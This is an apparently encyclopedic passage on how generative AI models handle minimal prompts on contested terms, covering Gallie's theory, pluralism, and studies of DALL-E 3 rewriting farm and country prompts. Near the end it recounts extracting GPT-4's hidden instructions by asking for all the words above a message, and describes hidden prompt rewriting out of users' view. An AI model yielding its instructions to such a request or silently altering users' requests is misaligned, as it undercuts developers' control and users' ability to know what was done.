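# What AI models should produce when the prompt is only a contested term

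## What a model has to decide when the prompt is only a contested term

Generative AI models turn a written request (the prompt) into text or a picture. Someone who types "a dairy farm" into an image generator has named a subject but not the country, the size of the herd, or whether the cows stand on grass or in a barn. The model has to decide these details to produce a picture. A language model that receives only the word "abortion" has an even wider choice. It can give a medical definition, summarize some country's law, present the arguments on each side, give a moral verdict, or ask what the user wants to know.

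A contested term is a word or phrase whose proper meaning, depiction or evaluation people dispute. A prompt that consists only of such a term is a minimal prompt, which names a subject but gives no side, purpose, audience or detail. A model's default is what it produces when the prompt leaves a choice open. When the prompt is only a contested term, the default can favour one side of the dispute even though nobody asked the model to take one.

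Neutrality and representativeness are conflicting standards for a good default. A neutral default favours no side of the dispute, while a representative one matches a stated distribution of facts in the world or of opinions among people. If 80% of a country's adults supported a policy, a model that represented their opinions would support it in four out of five answers, but a neutral model would never support it.

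One output is poor evidence of a model's default, because the same prompt can produce a different output on the next run. Over many runs, a default is a distribution of outputs. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how practitioners compare model outputs, describes a practitioner who recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times. Summaries of a distribution can also mislead. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines a default as the expected, or average, score over all continuations of a prompt, and notes that this average can be far from the most common output. If half of a model's outputs argue for open borders and half for closed borders, the average is neutral even though no single output is.

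Researchers score defaults in a few standard ways. They rate valence, which is how favourably or unfavourably an output portrays its subject. They also rate stance, which is the side of an issue that a text supports, usually on a five-point scale with a separate label for refusal. To test for unequal treatment, they use paired terms, which are two prompts that differ only in the side or group they name.

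### Disputes over values, over facts and over the concept

People who disagree about abortion mostly agree on what the word refers to. They disagree about whether it is permissible and what the law should allow, and more information about the procedure would not end the argument. By contrast, two people with the same opinion of dairy farming may still disagree about how to draw a dairy farm because they differ over which kind is typical. Counting could settle that once they agree on what to count (farms or cows, one country or the world). Many prompts involve both kinds of disagreement. "What do you think about immigration?" raises questions about wages and the number of immigrants, as well as what a country owes to outsiders.

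With some terms, the dispute is over the concept itself. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) gives the example of a painting. If someone says that it is painted in oils, an opponent may answer that it is tempera, and both know what would prove one of them right. If someone says that it is a work of art, the opponent may be disputing how to use the phrase "work of art". Gallie claims that some disputes of this second kind are rational even though no argument ever resolves them, because each side has "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

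Gallie illustrates a contested term with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team has its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, another on spin. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams admit this but still call their own side the true champions, because they also dispute what counts as playing best.

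Gallie draws seven conditions from this case. The concept must be appraisive, meaning it credits something with a valued achievement. That achievement must be internally complex, and people must be able to describe it differently depending on which part they rank highest. It must also be open to change in unpredictable circumstances. Each party must know that others contest its use of the word, and must partly understand their criteria. Gallie concedes that these five conditions would also fit a simple confusion, in which people use one word for two different things and need only notice that they are doing so. Two more conditions rule that out. All parties must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on what the exemplar achieved.

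Democracy, one of Gallie's real-world examples, can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that every citizen can equally attain office, or that citizens take a continuous active part in political life. If an image model responds to "democracy" with a ballot box, the picture emphasizes elections, whereas a town meeting would emphasize participation. Gallie also describes social justice in two ways, as reward according to merit and as co-operation that secures a decent life for everyone who takes part.

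Applied to AI models, Gallie's argument implies that a model can't simply look up the correct meaning of these terms and use it. Asking the user which sense they intend is also a problem. That works for "bank", where people accept both senses, but each party to a dispute about democracy thinks its own use is the proper one. A menu of senses presents these uses as equally acceptable, which all the parties reject. However, Gallie's account covers only terms that credit someone or something with an achievement. "A dairy farm" and "abortion" don't do this, and most of the terms that cause trouble for AI models are likewise contested without being essentially contested in Gallie's sense.

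### Eight policies

A developer has at least eight options for handling a prompt that is only a contested term. The table shows how each applies to a picture of a farm and to a written answer.

| Policy | "A dairy farm", to an image model | "Abortion", to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reading | The scene most users probably have in mind, every time | The kind of answer most users probably want |
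| Neutral | A scene that neither flatters nor condemns dairy farming | Facts in terms both sides accept, and no verdict |
| Representative of the world | Pastures and barns in their real proportions | An account that follows how, where and how often abortions take place |
| Representative of opinion | Scenes in proportion to how people picture a farm | Each view as often as a stated population holds it |
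| Balanced | Pasture and barn in one picture | The main positions side by side in one answer |
| Varied | Different scenes on different runs | Different plausible readings on different runs |
| Ask | A question about which kind of farm | A question about law, medicine or ethics |
| Decline | No picture | No answer on the issue |

The neutral policy has met the most principled opposition. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate views are political views too, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. They add that a model that is neutral on average can still give an individual user a slanted answer. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought it futile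 to pursue neutrality of effect. A model can avoid trying to help a side, but it can hardly guarantee that no side gains from what it writes.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but Fisher and colleagues do not use them to reject partial neutrality. They follow another philosopher, Joseph Raz, in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so one answer can be more neutral than another.

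Refusing to answer looks like the safest way to approximate neutrality. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair, safe and clear, but give it lower marks for usefulness and user control. It also stops being fair if the model refuses one side's questions more often than the other's. They list avoidance as a milder option, in which the model offers a related fact instead of an answer. For example, if someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the model might give the current share, which a reader may take as an endorsement of it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) accepts refusal as a possible form of neutrality and holds that it seems impossible for a model to answer without taking any view. A model built never to change anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so.

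### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect many people's values at once, which include more exact counterparts to the balanced policy and the policy of representing opinion.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. For a query x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives every answer in the window, either as a set or combined in one response. This is the balanced policy in the table. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and too loose a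 standard gives poorly supported views the same standing as strong ones.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully reflect a perspective someone specifies, such as a school of thought or a culture. This does little for a minimal prompt, which specifies no perspective. The model could only guess one from who seems to be asking.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each response with the same probability as a reference population does. Sorensen and colleagues intend this for uses such as simulating survey respondents, and they acknowledge the difficulties. A general chatbot has no obvious reference population. The model would often repeat common opinions even when they are harmful, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

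The Overton and distributional versions can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If 5% of people hold a reasonable view (again an invented figure), an Overton-pluralistic model includes it in every answer, while a distributionally pluralistic model gives it in only one answer out of twenty. Neither definition covers the policy of representing the world, because how cows live is a fact that a survey of opinions would not reveal.

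### What happens to a 60/40 split

A short formula shows where the remaining policies part ways. Let x be the prompt, y the output and z the detail that the prompt leaves open. Then

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) P(y|x,z)

The probability of an output given an ambiguous prompt can be calculated by considering each possible reading of the prompt. The probability of each reading given the prompt is multiplied by the probability of the output given that reading, and the results are added up. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this equation with z as the user's intended interpretation. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned the same idea into a procedure. For a question like "Who is the president of this country?", they generate clarifications that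 each name a country, then average the model's answers over them. How much the answers vary across clarifications indicates how much of the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from the model's lack of knowledge.

In an example with invented numbers, "a dairy farm" has two readings, pasture with probability 0.6 and barn with probability 0.4, and each reading always yields a picture of its own kind. The formula gives a pasture picture a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Over 1,000 pictures, a model that samples from this distribution draws about 600 pastures and 400 barns, while a model that always picks the more likely reading draws 1,000 pastures and no barns.

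Always picking the likelier reading still makes sense for each individual user. If 60% of users want a pasture, a model that always shows one satisfies 60% of them, while the sampling model satisfies 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who counts satisfied users has a reason to prefer the model that never shows a barn. The absence of barns is noticeable only to someone who looks at all the pictures together.

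The formula does not specify which probabilities to use for P(z|x), and much of the disagreement between policies is about this choice. They could be the shares of users who mean each reading, the shares in the world, or nearly equal weights so that every plausible reading appears. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) search for prompts on which image models are biased. In *MINETHEGAP*, they call the intended distribution "fundamentally unobservable" and substitute a set of prompt variations written by a language model. Their score treats images as biased when they fail to span those variations. To check the score, they compared its ranking of professions with US labour statistics, and air-conditioning installer came out as the most gender-biased profession on both. This agreement supports the score, but the score still depends on which distribution is chosen as the target. When one sex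 dominates a trade, images with the same imbalance are representative of the world but biased by a measure that requires every reading to be covered.

Hiremath and Hiremath call it ambiguity collapse when a prompt has many readings and the model's outputs hardly vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report an extreme case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the proportions, it settled on B, so the instruction did affect its answers. Asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, could not fix this. On some targets the model favored one option so heavily that a 70/30 split would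 have needed a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Choosing between letters is quite different from producing a picture of a farm, and GPT-4o is an older model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a model can describe the right proportions and still produce only one reading.

A varied default needs a method that counteracts this. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a database request, "what are the designs?" Ordinary sampling returned the same bare list of names in two of three tries, while the paper's diversity method returned three different readings. That helps people who see several outputs at once, as users of many image generators do, but a chatbot user normally sees only one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) therefore has the model give several interpretations, each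 with its answer, in a single response, with the earlier ones in context as it writes each new one. The result is closer to the balanced policy than to the varied one.

A model can ask which reading a user means only if it knows of more than one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model with information about only one of the films has no second reading to ask about, even though the question is ambiguous. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked directly, but otherwise simply answered it.

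The approach works only when a clarification can leave exactly one correct answer, as its definition requires. Naming the film does that. When the prompt is only "abortion", a clarifying question about law or medicine can narrow the topic, but no added detail gives the question of whether abortion is wrong a single answer that both sides would accept, because they disagree about values.

### Where defaults arise

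Training data is the most obvious source. According to CTPwiki's entry *Prompt*, an image model given a prompt that mentions an interior produces a house that reflects the dominant trends in its training data. Text models also reflect their training data when the prompt gives them almost no direction. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) tested models on minimal inputs with no topic. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Meta's Llama most often produced literary content.

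Later tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, narrows the spread. Jang and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, an open model with a fully public training pipeline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the distribution they asked for and the one they got was 0.236 before tuning. It rose at each of three tuning stages, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar pattern on opinion surveys. The distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of US respondents was 0.36 before tuning and 0.52 after, and it also grew for almost every other model they compared.

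Tuned models may also lean towards how things ought to be, which would make their defaults neither neutral nor representative. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of something, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the first numbers were near 3 whatever the question was, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day. They also report a shift towards the ideal in a second experiment, which avoids prior associations by using an invented hobby and invented health effects.

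Two further sources lie outside the trained model. Developers add hidden instructions, called system prompts; Fisher and colleagues mention Anthropic's, which direct the model away from subjective political questions. Image services may also apply prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt, out of the user's view, before the image model draws it. Because all four sources can affect the same output, one cannot tell from a slanted picture alone which of them produced the slant.

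### Midjourney's stock images

The phrase "default image" already has another use. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to stock pictures that the image generator Midjourney returns for words it cannot interpret. For example, the prompt "pagpag", Tagalog for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The researchers tried 130 such prompts, including rare names, misspellings, web addresses and Finnish words, and sorted the resulting 520 images by eye. Ten motifs recurred, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. In a set of 757,728 images from users' own short prompts, just under 5% fell into clusters of similar-looking images whose prompts had nothing in common.

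Those stock images come from a gap in vocabulary, and many unrelated prompts lead to the same picture. For "a dairy farm", the model has plenty of farms to draw on and produces one of several pictures that would fit. A user can notice when a stock image doesn't fit the prompt. When Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a stock image beside the prompt that had produced it, the average satisfaction was 2.4 out of 7. But a pasture full of cows matches the words "a dairy farm", so the person who typed them has no comparable sign that the model made a choice.

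## A dairy farm: images of pasture where most cows live indoors

For *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) sent the prompt "A dairy farm." 100 times to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, then ChatGPT's default image generator. All 100 pictures showed cows on pasture. For "A pig farm.", 99% of the pictures showed pigs outdoors on pasture or in mud. But according to figures they cite, fewer than 3% of lactating cows in the United States have access to pasture, and 98–99% of pigs there never go outdoors.

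The full study used 48 prompts. For each of the two farm types, the researchers wrote a bare prompt, a prompt for a "typical" farm, and a request for the reality of what most such farms look like. Each wording named either no country or one of three, and each of those versions was used with and without an instruction meant to block a hidden rewriting step. Each prompt produced 100 images, for a total of 4,800. GPT-4o sorted them into outdoor scenes, exclusively indoor scenes and "other", and the first author then checked every image and corrected 4.8% of the labels. The main analysis leaves out the "other" images, which made up 8.4% of the total.

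The table gives the results for prompts that named no country.

| Prompt | Ordinary use | With the instruction not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "A dairy farm." | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors |
| A typical dairy farm | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors |
| The reality of most dairy farms | 94% outdoors | 77% outdoors (the rewriting continued) |
| "A pig farm." | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| A typical pig farm | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
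| The reality of most pig farms | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors (the rewriting continued) |

IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026), a news report on the study from November 2026, gives the same 94% and 91%. It calls DALL-E 3 ChatGPT's "former" default generator, so the percentages don't describe what ChatGPT draws now, although the headline suggests they do.

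### Between the prompt and the picture

GPT-4 revised each prompt before DALL-E 3 generated an image from it. OpenAI had instructed GPT-4 to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions, remove public figures and brand names, and vary the skin tones of any people. ChatGPT didn't show users the revised prompt, but OpenAI's API returned it to programmers, so researchers can study it.

A blog post about a talk that Sheng gave to students, *guest speaker sky sheng*, reproduces one revised prompt in full. The original request was for an image that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like". The revised prompt describes "a typical dairy farm landscape during the daytime", with Holstein cows grazing on lush green grass, clusters of trees for shade, and a large red barn with white trim in front of rolling hills. Farm workers are milking the cows by machine, apparently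 in the same field. The revision reduces "accurately", "reality" and "most" to "typical". An image model that followed it perfectly would draw a pasture, even if it could draw cows in a barn just as well.

DALL-E 3 could draw barns when its prompts were left mostly unrewritten. OpenAI's documentation suggested a sentence that might limit the rewriting by telling the system to add no detail and use the prompt as it is. Sheng and colleagues put this sentence before their prompts, checked the text that came back, and found that it had worked for at least 99% of the bare and "typical" prompts. Most of the dairy pictures then showed cows indoors, reaching their feed through metal barriers, and nearly all the pig pictures showed pigs behind railings on concrete floors.

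Most of the pastures disappeared when the rewriting stopped, so the language model was adding them. This goes against an earlier prediction by Hagendorff and colleagues, who expected image generators to produce pastoral farms because large photo collections such as ImageNet mostly show farm animals outdoors. If that were the main cause, the pastures should have remained.

Why it did so is unknown. OpenAI has published one version of its rewriting instructions but not the full guidelines, which might include something about animals. Sheng and colleagues speculate that developers found ordinary indoor farming too disturbing to show, and they report that ChatGPT refused to draw some routine farm practices. GPT-4 may instead have learned from its training text that farms have meadows. In either case, OpenAI's tests might not have revealed the problem. Sheng and colleagues found that 93 of 8,000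 prompts OpenAI had used to evaluate DALL-E 3 involved cattle. Of these, 58 described pastoral scenes and six described cows indoors.

The blocking method made the revisions of the "reality" prompts simpler but never stopped them. The result matters most for these prompts, so it is a significant limitation that nobody knows what DALL-E 3 would have drawn from those words alone. The method may also be less dependable than the farm study suggests. *Human asymmetries in AI art*, another study of DALL-E 3, found that a similar instruction often failed to stop the revisions.

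Sheng and colleagues also ran a pilot with another image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, making ten pictures per prompt. Most were close-ups of one to three animals. A close-up doesn't imply that a cow lives indoors or on pasture, but it also shows little of the farm.

### Pasture is the accurate picture in New Zealand

When a prompt named a country and the rewriting was turned off, the pictures differed by country. The next table compares them with the real-world figures that Sheng and colleagues collected.

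| | Bare prompt | "Typical" | Real-world figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy, United States | 4% on pasture | 10% | under 3% |
| Dairy, Germany | 6% on pasture | 15% | 50% in 2012, projected to reach 5% by 2025 |
| Dairy, New Zealand | 29% on pasture | 57% | 99% |
| Pigs, United States | 95% indoors | 89% | 98–99% |
| Pigs, Spain | 84% indoors | 75% | 94.9% |
| Pigs, Australia | 76% indoors | 65% | about 90% |

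Without prompt revision, the American pictures come close to the American figures, but New Zealand's are far off, even though the model put the three countries in the right order. With revision on, 90% to 100% of the pictures showed pastoral scenes for all three countries and all three wordings. Revision therefore made the pictures of American and German dairy farms much less accurate and those of New Zealand farms more accurate. Turning it off shows what the image model does by itself, but doesn't always make the pictures more accurate.

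The prompt "a dairy farm" doesn't specify a country, so a developer who wants a representative default first has to choose which place it should represent. That could be the country the user is writing from, the countries where most users live, or the whole world. Sheng and colleagues point out that intensive farming is less common in developing countries, apart from China, so a worldwide default would probably include more outdoor scenes than one based on rich countries.

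The right share of pasture images also depends on whether one counts farms or cows. Suppose a region has 90 farms that each keep 20 cows on grass and 10 farms that each keep 2,000 cows in barns (invented numbers). Pasture farms make up 90% of the farms but hold only 1,800 of the 21,800 cows, or about 8%. A model should draw pasture in nine images out of ten if it represents farms, but in fewer than one out of ten if it represents cows. The real statistics mix these units too. Sheng and colleagues give the American figure as a share of lactating cows but New Zealand's as a share of farms. They also write of cows with "access to pasture", while IBTimes UK describes the American figure as cows "primarily kept on pasture". A herd that grazes in summer and spends the winter in a barn could meet the first description but not the second, and a single picture can show only one of those seasons.

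These choices would change the right share of pasture images, but hardly any would make it 100%. Any reference population with a fair number of American or German cows has many cows indoors. The all-pasture default roughly represents New Zealand and few other places in the study.

Users don't seem able to correct this easily with a better adjective. With the rewriting blocked, Sheng and colleagues' results include eight pairs of prompts that differ only in the word "typical", two without a country and six with one. In all eight, adding the word moved the pictures away from indoor housing. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as the drop from 60% to 56% for dairy farms in general, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight went the same way. "Typical" may produce images of a textbook farm instead of the most common kind, much as GPT-4's first numbers leaned towards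 the ideal in Sivaprasad and colleagues' experiments.

### The defence that users want the familiar picture

Someone who types "a dairy farm" into an image generator may want a picture for a birthday card or a children's story and have no interest in housing statistics. On this view, pasture is the right reading of the prompt. Sheng and colleagues concede that DALL-E 3's default arguably matches the public's preference for naturalness and for animals that can roam outdoors. They know of no research on whether people prefer realistic or pastoral farm pictures from AI.

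This is a reasonable defence for the bare prompt, and nothing in the study refutes it. It is weaker for the "reality" prompts, because a person who asks what most dairy farms really look like has ruled out the storybook farm. If the rewriting step followed users' intentions, the share of outdoor scenes should have fallen steeply, but it fell only from 100% to 94% for dairy farms and from 99% to 91% for pig farms. Someone who asks about "most" farms probably isn't asking for a photographic style, though "reality" sometimes means that. A simpler explanation for both results is that the language model added much the same scenery whatever the user asked for.

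The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* describes an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, on how rewriting affects people who know what image they want. Jahani and colleagues showed each of 1,891 participants a target image and had them write ten prompts in a row to reproduce it as closely as possible. They randomly assigned participants to the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting. DALL-E 3 came closer to the targets than DALL-E 2, but rewriting removed nearly 58% of that advantage. The researchers got a larger improvement over DALL-E 2 by running prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 unchanged than participants got with rewriting.

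The participants had an exact picture to match, so added detail could easily lead them away from it. A user with no particular farm in mind may lose nothing, and may like the result better. A user who wants to see what dairy farms are really like is closer to the participants. But the participants could compare each result with the target and change their next prompt, and those using DALL-E 3 did write longer and more descriptive prompts. A user who asks because they don't know what dairy farms look like has nothing to compare the meadow with.

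### Barns as criticism, meadows as advertising

Sheng and colleagues cite evidence that the public thinks of pasture as "natural", "healthy" and "caring", and associates indoor housing with poor health and even cruelty. A viewer with these associations may see even an accurate picture of an ordinary barn as an attack on dairy farming. Sentient's *Fact Check*, from a news site that reports on factory farming, describes green fields and grassy hills as common images in the marketing of meat, dairy and eggs. A model that shows these scenes every time by default produces images that resemble advertisements, even if no one intended that.

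Pictures of indoor farming also differ in how favourable they are. Sentient's report on the farm study, *AI Images Can Obscure the Reality of Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026), led with a picture of a pig in a gestation crate, a stall that severely restricts a sow's movement. This is far more unfavourable than the picture IBTimes UK chose, of cows eating through a metal barrier in a Polish shed. DALL-E 3's indoor scenes were at the gentle end of this range. The animals always looked clean and healthy, and the pigs had intact curly tails, although intensive farms commonly remove part of the tail to prevent tail-biting. These scenes were fairly representative of where the animals live but flattering about their condition.

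A developer who wants a neutral farm picture may therefore not find one. But the complaint against the meadow is stronger, because the picture misrepresents how most American cows live. Someone who finds the ordinary barn hostile is reacting to a true picture based on their own values, or on what they expect other people's values to be. People who differ in those values can still agree on the facts, as the three researchers do. One is a vegan, one eats animal products every day, and one grew up on a cattle ranch.

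They also warn that people who discover how far the pictures are from real farms may lose trust in both AI and the livestock industry. If pastoral pictures end up in the training data of later models, they add, the error could reinforce itself. They compare this to AI-generated images of baby peacocks, which look little like real ones and have come to dominate image search results. Both predictions are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

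### Koalas, snow and "traditional" dress

Prompt revision also changes how image models show people and countries. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 for a couple cooking at home and for a group playing soccer in a park, once for each of 208 countries. The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46% of the revised cooking prompts, although it was not in the original. For a couple from Saudi Arabia, the revision added traditional clothes, a traditional dish and a kitchen with geometric patterns. Someone wore traditional dress in 52.88% of the cooking images.

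Only 4.33% of the revised soccer prompts contained "traditional", yet 27.4% of the soccer pictures showed someone in traditional dress, and 17.31% showed clothes impractical for the game. The share with impractical clothes was 52% for the Middle East and North Africa and zero for North America. Alsudais concludes that revision probably contributes but can't be the only cause. The cooking figures are another reason for caution, since "traditional" appeared in the prompts much more often than traditional clothes appeared in the pictures. In some of those prompts, the word may have described only the food.

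Automatic checks may fail to catch the pattern. Alsudais had three models score how well each picture matched its prompt. For the original cooking prompt, all three gave higher average scores to the pictures with traditional dress. Those pictures come from different countries than the rest, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who relied on such scores could mistake the stereotype for a better answer.

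Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the rewriting step itself, including in newer systems. Their test set, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 everyday prompts such as "a living room". Each appears once in English with no country and 31 times with a named place, in a language used there, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They collected revised prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

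Some of the revisions are odd. Asked for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's rewriter put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground. A prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt became one for a person running along the Nile with the pyramids in the background. Prompts that named no country also gained unrequested detail. Imagen's rewriter turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, although the prompt did not specify the partners' sex.

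To measure how far naming a place changes the revision, Urman and colleagues convert each revised prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compute

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

where e₀ is the vector for the prompt with no country and e_c is the vector for the same prompt with a country. A score of 0 means that the country made no difference. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. A prompt that names no place therefore gets a description close to the one for the United States. Language may account for some of this ordering, since the baseline was in English and most of the other prompts weren't.

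The default description resembles the rewriter's version of the United States, which isn't necessarily accurate. In the farm study, the revised prompts for American dairy farms also led to images of pasture.

A high markedness score can be harmless, because a Finnish living room may well look different from an American one. Urman and colleagues therefore also score what they call flattening, in which the same few words turn up regardless of topic. This score averages prevalence, the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of one place, and spread, the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest. Only 15–22% of the words added for them were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. For Finland, snow appeared even in prompts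 about advertising, politics and family life. The ranking depends partly on the use of a plain average, which lets a high spread make up for a low prevalence (0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55). A measure that required both to be high would rate Switzerland and Finland lower.

In the farm study, revision made dairy farms in three countries look alike, but here it exaggerates the differences between countries. Both effects would follow if the rewriter adds the most recognizable scenery for whatever the prompt names, such as a meadow for a farm or snow for Finland.

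An image model might draw stereotypes even if the revised prompt didn't contain them. To test whether the revisions cause the stereotypes in the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and revised prompts from GPT-Image to two open image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2, and kept all other settings the same. A third model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the descriptions. The revised prompts raised the flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. "Kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the revised prompts, as did "pub" and "cobblestone" for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the image models already produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

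This is good evidence that rewriting adds stereotypes, though it covers only four English-speaking contexts and one rewriter. A smaller test on Switzerland had a similar result. But rewriting is not the only cause. In the three commercial systems, only 33–46% of the words that set a country's pictures apart were already distinctive in the revised prompts, so the rest must have come from a later stage or from the description of the pictures.

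DALL-E 3 refused to generate images for 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% of those about Taiwan and roughly half of those about Russia and Ukraine, compared with under 17% for the English-speaking contexts. Of the newer systems, Imagen refused no prompts, and GPT-Image's refusals were not heavily skewed toward any context.

All of these studies relied on companies returning the revised prompt to programmers. Urman and colleagues had planned to include an xAI system that also rewrites prompts. Around March 2026, before they could collect their data, the interface from xAI, Elon Musk's company, began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

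## People left undescribed: DALL·E 2 in 2022 and Gemini in 2024

Someone who types "a CEO" into an image generator hasn't mentioned the person's sex, race or age, but the picture will show all three. OpenAI ran into this problem with DALL·E 2, which it opened to a limited group of users in April 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test on two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one trained on the full image collection and the other only on images that had passed filters for sexual and violent content. For "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, perhaps because the collection more often showed women in sexualized contexts.

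To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its toy example, filters remove 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a collection that is half cats and half dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. Reweighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" back to within 1% of their original values. But the original collection had led to more images of male CEOs than female ones, so this correction could only bring that imbalance back.

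### DALL·E 2 and the unfinished sign

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a correction that went further. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* introduced a technique meant to produce images of people that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no baseline, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The result also doesn't show that the proportions matched the world's population, because users would notice diverse people at many proportions.

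OpenAI didn't say how the technique worked, but users found out with unfinished prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, one of which produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". If the system added a word to the end of such a prompt, that word would become the text on the sign. An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the system did add a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

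Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. They argue that the uncorrected model accurately reproduced the whiteness that dominates Western visual culture, so its output wasn't a statistical error. Still, someone who asks for a firefighter sees only the pictures, and those did become more varied. OpenAI's secrecy is harder to defend, because users couldn't tell which details came from words it had added to their prompts.

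OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) states that people in trial users' images were mostly white, young and female, and that OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's prompt revision to describe more varied people. OpenAI conceded that the result might not match the population of any region. It also warned that revision could change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to nonhuman things.

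The system card gave no target proportions, but GPT-4's hidden instructions did. In December 2023, Derek Leben got GPT-4 to repeat them by asking for all the words above his message. The instructions were to use different descents "with EQUAL probability", according to a post he wrote with Vincent Conitzer on an Oxford University blog about AI ethics. A month later, Conitzer found that the rule was gone. Within eighteen months, OpenAI had moved from matching the world's population to equal shares, and then to no visible target. Neither Leben nor Conitzer knows why OpenAI removed the rule.

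### Gemini's Vikings and German soldiers

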